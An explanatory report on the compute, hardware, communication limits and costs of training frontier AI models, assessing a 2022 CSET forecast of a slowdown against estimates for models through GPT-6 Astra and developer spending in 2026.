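# Bottlenecks on scaling deep learning: training cost, communication between processors, and the supply of AI chips

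## What does it take to train a large model?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks instead of writing out a program's behaviour by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the output fits a large body of examples. The models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are mostly transformers, a type of network whose computation is nearly all multiplication of large tables of numbers. Researchers measure this computation in FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers, and call the total compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest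 known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It is trained to predict the next token at every position in a text. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the network layer by layer, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss, computed from these probabilities, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually follows. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each parameter, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Memory rarely has room for a whole batch, so the software repeats the two passes on one portion at a time and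 adds up the gradients. After the last portion, it updates the parameters, moving each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Batches typically contain one to ten million tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, used batches of about 3.2 million tokens, which Avesani and colleagues calculate is equal to about 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. At that batch size, training on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens takes about 94,000 updates. The updates have to happen in order because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

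### Counting the arithmetic

The cost of all this follows from a short calculation. Nearly all of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices. In the forward pass each of them multiplies one input number, and the product joins a running sum: two FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass needs two further multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One gives the gradients of the parameters themselves. The other gives the gradients of the layer's inputs, without which the layer before it could not compute its own. That adds four FLOP, for a total of six:

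training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate throughout *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Recent work such as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, still derives it the same way.

We can test the rule on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 2% higher than the budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher.

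The rule leaves out attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with the earlier tokens in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, the ratio of attention to all other computation is about T/8d, where T is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the network's layers. For a width of around 8,000, attention adds little at 4,000 tokens but makes up half the total at 64,000. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so for them N should count only the parameters active for a given token. Finally, the rule covers learning from existing text, but developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at a task and the training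 procedure reinforces the good ones. Generating those attempts takes extra computation.

Older sources often give compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), best known for its 3.4-month doubling time, uses the unit and compares it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. Training Chinchilla took about 6,800 petaFLOP/s-days, and training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million.

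### Why developers want more compute

Developers pay for larger runs because the result is fairly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a smooth power law as parameters, data or compute increased, provided that the other factors were not limiting it. When compute was used optimally, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Small differences in loss go with visible differences in ability, and because the curve is regular, developers can use cheap runs to estimate how well an expensive one will perform.

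Researchers have disagreed about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model and dataset should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each parameter adjustment, which developers normally reduce over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for all their models, regardless of the amount of data. Partway through such a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end at that point. This made short runs look worse than they were and biased the result toward large models.

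The reasoning behind the newer result is easy to follow. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, the second term is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited data. With 6 × N × D fixed, a larger N shrinks one penalty and enlarges the other, and the best choice lies where the two effects cancel. If α and β are about equal, as the fits suggest, that point has the same ratio of tokens to parameters at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supplies the numbers: with both exponents near 0.35, a ratio of 20 corresponds to B being about 2.85 times A.

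Twenty tokens per parameter has become the usual rule of thumb. Substituting D = 20N into the formula for compute gives 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute.

Many developers now deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Running a model takes only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token, so it uses as much compute as training once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on. With enough use, a smaller model trained on more tokens can therefore use less compute overall. Meta's Llama 3 8B trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). By the rule of six, its training took more compute than Chinchilla's, though Chinchilla is about nine times larger.

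| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6 × N × D (FLOP) | PetaFLOP/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3,600 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5,800 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 6,800 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.3 × 10²³ | 8,400 |

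### From arithmetic to machines

The same total can be reached from the hardware side:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for useful work on the model. It is always well below 100%, partly because the arithmetic units can process data faster than it arrives from memory or other chips. When a developer hasn't published a figure, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models.

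Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now commonly used for comparison, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, training Chinchilla would take one H100 about 63 years, or 10,000 of them a little over two days. At the same utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 100,000 H100s about six and a half months.

Compute can therefore grow through more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Epoch AI has estimated each contribution for leading models since 2018. The number of chips per run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of runs by 1.53 and the peak speed of the chips by 1.41. Multiplying these gives about 3.6, which is less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measures directly for growth in total compute, because the records for many models are incomplete. Utilisation seems to have added little, perhaps a factor of 1.1 a year, though that estimate rests on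 only 22 models.

Using more chips has been the largest factor in the growth of training compute, accounting for about 40% of it on a logarithmic scale. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares a Google run on 800 processors in 2016 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth, but they may not be able to get much longer. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense and expects leading models to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If so, more of the growth will have to come from using more chips or faster ones.

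Training a large model takes many chips because of memory as well as speed. An AI chip computes on data from high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package and holds tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. During training, the gradients, the intermediate results and the records that the update procedure keeps for each parameter often bring the total to four to ten times the size of the model, according to Avesani and colleagues. Engineers therefore have to split large models across many chips.

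Each server holds several of those chips, joined by very fast links. A slower network of cables and switches connects the servers, which stand in racks inside a data centre that provides power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion.

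### Three uses for the same chips

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes up only part of a developer's compute. Developers first use compute to run smaller experiments, generate synthetic training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock market filings. Developing a model therefore costs much more than its final run. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

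Inference, the running of finished models for users, also needs chips. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, well under half of what it spent on research and development. In 2025 it split its compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which puts the company's total at the end of that year at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer short of chips can enlarge its next training run by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users, but it needs experiments to learn which ideas are worth a large run and revenue from users to pay for it.

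Three bottlenecks could slow the growth of training compute. Larger runs cost more unless the price of compute falls as fast as the runs grow, and developers can raise only so much money. As more processors share a run, exchanging data takes up time they could spend on arithmetic. The chips and their memory come from a handful of manufacturers, which take years to expand their output.

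## What did the 2022 forecast of a slowdown claim, and was it right?

In *AI and compute* (May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, estimated how much compute the best-known AI results since 2012 had taken. Their estimates start with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular. It trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, using about 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017, took more than 300,000 times as much. Compute doubled every 3.4 months along a line fitted through the results. If it had followed Moore's law, under which the power of a microchip doubles about every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold.

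Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they estimated them from the hardware and the training time, usually assuming a utilisation of a third. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this large. They thought most of the growth came from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. They expected cost to end the trend eventually, but they saw room for several more years of growth because the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

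### The forecast

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extrapolated the growth trend in training compute and concluded that it would soon end, if it hadn't already. The report considered three obstacles together, namely cost, chip supply and communication between processors.

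The cost projection starts from the rental price of Google's TPU v3, one of the cheapest AI chips per operation at the time. At its advertised top speed, a TPU v3 took about 57 hours and cost about $450 to do one petaFLOP/s-day of computation. By the end of 2021 the trend line had reached just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, so a model on the line would have cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost would pass that of the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), in October 2022, that of the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) in May 2023, and the gross domestic product of the United States in June 2026. Since nobody would spend that much on a model, Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest.

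Lohn and Musser then asked whether enough chips would exist. Manufacturers shipped 123 million graphics processors of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia's share was about 15%, or about 75 million a year at that rate. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that they also received 37% of its chips, about 28 million. Nvidia had 80% of the data-centre market, which implied a total of about 35 million accelerators a year from all manufacturers. They knew this was probably too high, because a data-centre chip costs far more than a gaming chip, so the same revenue represents fewer chips.

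If accelerators lasted three years, the world's data centres would hold about 105 million of them. If each ran non-stop for those three years at 163 teraFLOP/s, a speed that researchers had measured on Nvidia's A100, together they would perform about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ petaFLOP/s-days of computation. The trend line reached that level in December 2025, when training one model would have required all of these accelerators for three years.

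Lohn and Musser gave an example of the third obstacle, communication between processors, but made no projection. Nvidia and Microsoft used 4,480 GPUs to train Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model they announced in October 2021. Each copy of the model took up 280 GPUs, with its layers spread over 35 servers and each layer split among eight GPUs. The GPUs had to exchange results throughout training, and Lohn and Musser called managing this traffic "arguably the main impediment" to larger models. They added that some experts doubted developers could split transformers across many more processors than they already did.

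### Why large errors barely moved the dates

Many of these inputs were rough, but the trend is so steep that this matters little. If a price or a chip count is wrong by a factor k, the date at which the line reaches a given limit moves by

3.4 × log₂(k) months

A tenfold error moves the forecast date by about eleven months. Lohn and Musser found a similar shift when they checked their chip count. If supply was wrong by a factor of ten, the date moved from December 2025 to December 2026. Their cost estimate also assumed that chips always ran at full speed. At a more realistic utilisation of 30 to 50%, costs would be two to three times higher, and every date on the cost curve would come three to six months earlier.

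Falling prices help only slightly more. On the trend, compute doubles about 3.5 times a year. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, that takes away half a doubling a year, so cost still doubles about three times a year. The cost of training the largest model then overtakes US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the date is November 2026.

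The growth rate does matter. We can repeat the calculation starting from GPT-3, which Lohn and Musser priced at $1.65 million in 2020, and assume that compute grows fivefold a year. The cost then passes US GDP around 2030 at constant prices, or around 2033 if compute per dollar doubles every two years. The forecast's dates were therefore reliable only for a model that was still on OpenAI's trend line for training compute.

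By 2022 there was good evidence that no model was on the trend line. The line implied about 20,000 petaFLOP/s-days of training compute when GPT-3 came out, but GPT-3 used 3,640. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* had pointed out in 2021 that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once in three years, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser are not quite consistent here. They describe the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but also cite GPT-3's position below the line as a sign that growth had begun to slow.

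### How far compute fell below the line

Doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, each year. At that rate, the trend line rises from a million petaFLOP/s-days at the end of 2021 to about 5 × 10⁹ in mid-2025, or 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, a run of that size would have cost more than $2 trillion. The largest run with a public estimate at that time, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousandth as much. The trend line had passed Grok 4's level in the autumn of 2022.

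| Model | Release | Estimated compute (FLOP) | OpenAI's trend at that date (FLOP) | Trend divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 80 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 400 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁹ | 1,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10³⁰ | 9,000 |

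This comparison favors the trend, because the line Lohn and Musser used runs well below AlphaGo Zero. Grok 4 would fall about 50,000 times below a line with the same slope that starts at AlphaGo Zero.

Training compute still grew very fast. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown four- to sixfold a year for leading language models since 2020 (90% confidence interval). The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.2-fold a year. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, finds 4.3-fold a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. At that rate, compute doubles in a little under six months, which is slower than the 3.4 months OpenAI reported but about four times as fast as Moore's law.

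The individual estimates are less certain than they look. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4's training compute is 57% of what the chips could have done in those hours at peak 16-bit speed. This utilisation is nearly twice Epoch AI's default of 30%, so either xAI ran its chips unusually efficiently or one of the figures is wrong. An error of a factor of two would hardly change a thousandfold gap, but it would matter for claims about year-to-year growth.

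### The GPT-4 that Lohn and Musser imagined

Lohn and Musser also estimated what particular future models would need, and these estimates have proved more accurate than the trend line. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, so they defined it as a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. They used the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to calculate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days, or 7,600 GPUs running for a year, and cost about $200 million.

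OpenAI released the real GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 240,000 petaFLOP/s-days, a little over half the CSET figure. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a leak that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined suggests that training used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is about 6,500 GPU-years, compared with a forecast of 7,600.

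The forecast's compute figure was about right, but the model it imagined would have had unusually little training data for its size. By the rule of six, 450,000 petaFLOP/s-days is enough to train 17.5 trillion parameters on only about 370 billion tokens, or one token for every 47 parameters. Under the rule of twenty tokens per parameter, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' work two months after the CSET report, the same compute best suits a model of about 570 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens.

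Lohn and Musser also considered a model with 100 trillion parameters, which would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. They thought this price very high but within the means of a nation-state. At their assumed speed per GPU, the training would take about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. A private company, xAI, reached this level three years after the report. It also paid far less. Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $84 per petaFLOP/s-day. The price of compute had fallen faster than in either of the falling-price cases that Lohn and Musser plotted.

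### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

For a while in 2025, it looked as though developers were turning away from larger runs. OpenAI had used about a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the one before. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, it aimed for a tenfold increase. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI spread the run over several, according to its chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

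Epoch AI has listed GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's, but marks the figure as low-precision. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. In its test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its separate estimate of how many chips the run used, and for how many days, implies 0.9 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation. That range includes a tenfold increase over GPT-4, so tenfold is more likely than threefold.

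GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, even though extra compute seems to have helped it as much as expected. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI itself thought the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. tmychow's essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which have between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to work out how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as that relationship predicted for ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better. It disappointed people because a cheaper way to improve models had appeared.

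The method that needed less compute was a new kind of post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text (pre-training). Until late 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Then they learned to improve models by reinforcement learning on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving varies a lot between benchmarks.

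OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have meant more experiments, more training problems and more time, while competitors kept moving ahead. It instead applied them to a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months, while the company also needed GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

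In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, not just OpenAI's, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even as the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Grok 4 was the largest run of its time but not clearly better than its smaller rivals. Lohn, commenting on it in Transformer, thought xAI had tried to build a better model by brute force, because spending more on compute is expensive but easier than improving algorithms.

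This was a late and partial success for the CSET forecast, which had predicted progress from better methods. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less. The savings were also hard to repeat. Epoch AI noted that post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon rival pre-training, after which tripling it would mean nearly tripling the whole budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

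### The largest runs of 2026

That prediction appears to have come true. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's outside estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the highest in its database, according to Our World in Data. OpenAI itself has described the run in terms of chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, says the pre-training took place at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that 400,000 GPUs will follow.

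If the estimates are right, the record has only doubled since Grok 3 came out nineteen months earlier, which is about 1.6-fold a year. This may be a real slowdown, or the largest runs may be missing from the data. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is for a model from Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) as speculative.

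### What the forecast got right

Lohn and Musser were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. This was easy to predict because the trend had probably ended before they wrote, and no economy can keep up with a cost that grows 11.5-fold a year. They also correctly expected growth to slow gradually rather than stop. But their method could not predict how fast compute would grow after that, and their broader conclusion failed on this point. They expected developers to move away from "more compute" as their main strategy and advised governments to put talent ahead of computing power. Compute instead remained a main route to better models. Astra used about 1,600 times the compute of Gopher, one of the largest models of late 2021, an average increase of 4.7-fold a year.

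The evidence differs for the forecast's three obstacles. Cost has so far been much less of an obstacle than predicted. Chip supply did hold developers back, but long before one model could use up the world's stock. By 2025, a single company could not spare enough of its own chips for the training run it might have wanted. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, far too slowly to support the old trend. The claim about communication between processors has the least support. Megatron-Turing NLG trained on 4,480 GPUs, GPT-4 on about 25,000 and Astra on more than 100,000, so communication did not stop developers from using over twenty times as many processors.

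## What does a frontier training run cost, and how long can spending grow?

To price a training run, divide its FLOP by the useful work that one chip does in an hour, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by the hourly price of a chip:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

At 40% utilisation, an Nvidia H100 rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP an hour. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would therefore need about 350 million chip-hours, or some 160,000 chips running for 90 days.

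Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for chips of this class. At those prices, the run costs between $530 million and $1.05 billion, or about $700 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's lower estimate for Grok 4, $490 million, also works out to $2 an hour but is based on fewer chip-hours.

Utilisation affects the cost as much as price does. At 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the run costs $940 million. Reinforcement learning costs even more per FLOP, because generating attempts at a task uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for it in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, each FLOP costs four times as much as at 40%. They also assume that peak speed is about 50% higher in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, so training in 8-bit would save a third of the chip-hours if utilisation stayed the same.

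A developer in a hurry may pay more than these rates. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. This cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the company's stock market filing, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

### Renting, owning and buying

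A company that owns its chips still has them after a training run, so the run costs it the value the chips lost during that time, plus electricity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assumed that chips lose value at the rate that performance per dollar improves in newer chips. At that rate, a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year, and a 90-day run costs about 8% of the chips' value at the start.

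This is why Cottier and colleagues could estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy but the training run cost only $40 million. Suppose the A100 chips had been on the market for two years when training began. By the 72% rule, they had already lost nearly half their value, leaving about $420 million. A run of 90 to 100 days reduces that by a little over 8%, or $35 million, and electricity accounts for most of the remaining $5 million.

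Estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those from this method. Cloud providers have to recover the cost of their buildings and make a profit. Cottier and colleagues expected public rental prices to overstate what large developers pay, since most of them own their chips or have private agreements.

The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost $700 million on rented chips, would therefore cost roughly $350 million on owned chips. Buying the whole data centre would cost far more. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price one with 160,000 H100s would cost $8 billion. The $350 million is relevant to whether a model can earn back its cost, and the $8 billion to who can afford to train one.

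### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

Cottier and colleagues used 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip to estimate the cost of training 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release. The cost of the final training run, on owned chips, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Growth was almost the same, 2.5-fold a year, when they used rental prices. Google does not sell its TPUs, so they estimated what those chips cost to make. Excluding models trained on TPUs, growth was about threefold a year. Costs grew more slowly than compute because each FLOP was getting cheaper.

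On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the total cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, with experiments and staff counted. With equity included, pay for researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49% of this total, hardware for 47 to 64% and energy for 2 to 6%. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284, but staff made up nearly the same percentage of the total for both, because the hardware cost of development also rose, from $4 million to $90 million.

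Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring the cost of a training run to about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Cottier and colleagues therefore forecast billion-dollar runs by 2027. They noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected one as early as 2024, but OpenAI, at least, had none that year, since its final runs cost about $500 million in total.

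The 2027 forecast looks good so far. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) would cost about $920 million. The H100 example above (40% utilisation, $2 an hour) gives $1.3 billion, though OpenAI probably paid less per FLOP if it used newer chips. Both figures are based on near-rental prices. Training on owned chips might cost half as much, which would make the forecast about ten months early, a small error for a three-year extrapolation from scattered data.

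### What the final run leaves out

A billion dollars would still be a fraction of the cost of developing such a model. The shares of final runs given earlier for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai correspond to the following dollar amounts.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share of final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
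| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated how much of it went to final runs from the training compute of the models each company released, shifting the period by three months because developers pay for compute before release. They converted FLOP into dollars with the formula at the start of this section and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any unknown FLOP count. OpenAI's figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

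MiniMax's share is the least certain. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu call this estimate a lower bound because they could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total.

They had expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, because followers can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

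The shares suggest that the 2024 study underestimated development costs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. In Denain and Wu's figures, the companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on research and development compute as on final runs. Part of the difference arises because company totals also include basic research and unreleased models, and because experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar. Even so, a developer considering a $1 billion run should probably budget several billion.

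### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

The company's revenue has grown even faster. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of Anthropic's year-end projections, which put compute at $6.8 billion of $9.7 billion in expenses. Official figures are available for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, and *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, gives compute as a share of revenue in the second and third quarters. First-quarter figures can be calculated by subtracting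 the second quarter from the first half.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | 151% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

OpenAI's accounts are harder to break down. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, including salaries, and nearly $6 billion to marketing and other expenses, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese news agency 财联社. The remaining $9 billion or so presumably went mostly to serving users. If OpenAI also spent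 the $9 billion it had projected for research compute, it would have spent roughly $18 billion on compute in 2025.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, nearly three times as much. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) gives first-quarter figures of $8.6 billion for research and development and $3.5 billion for the cost of revenue, mainly inference. Together these come to $48 billion at an annual rate, although that includes salaries.

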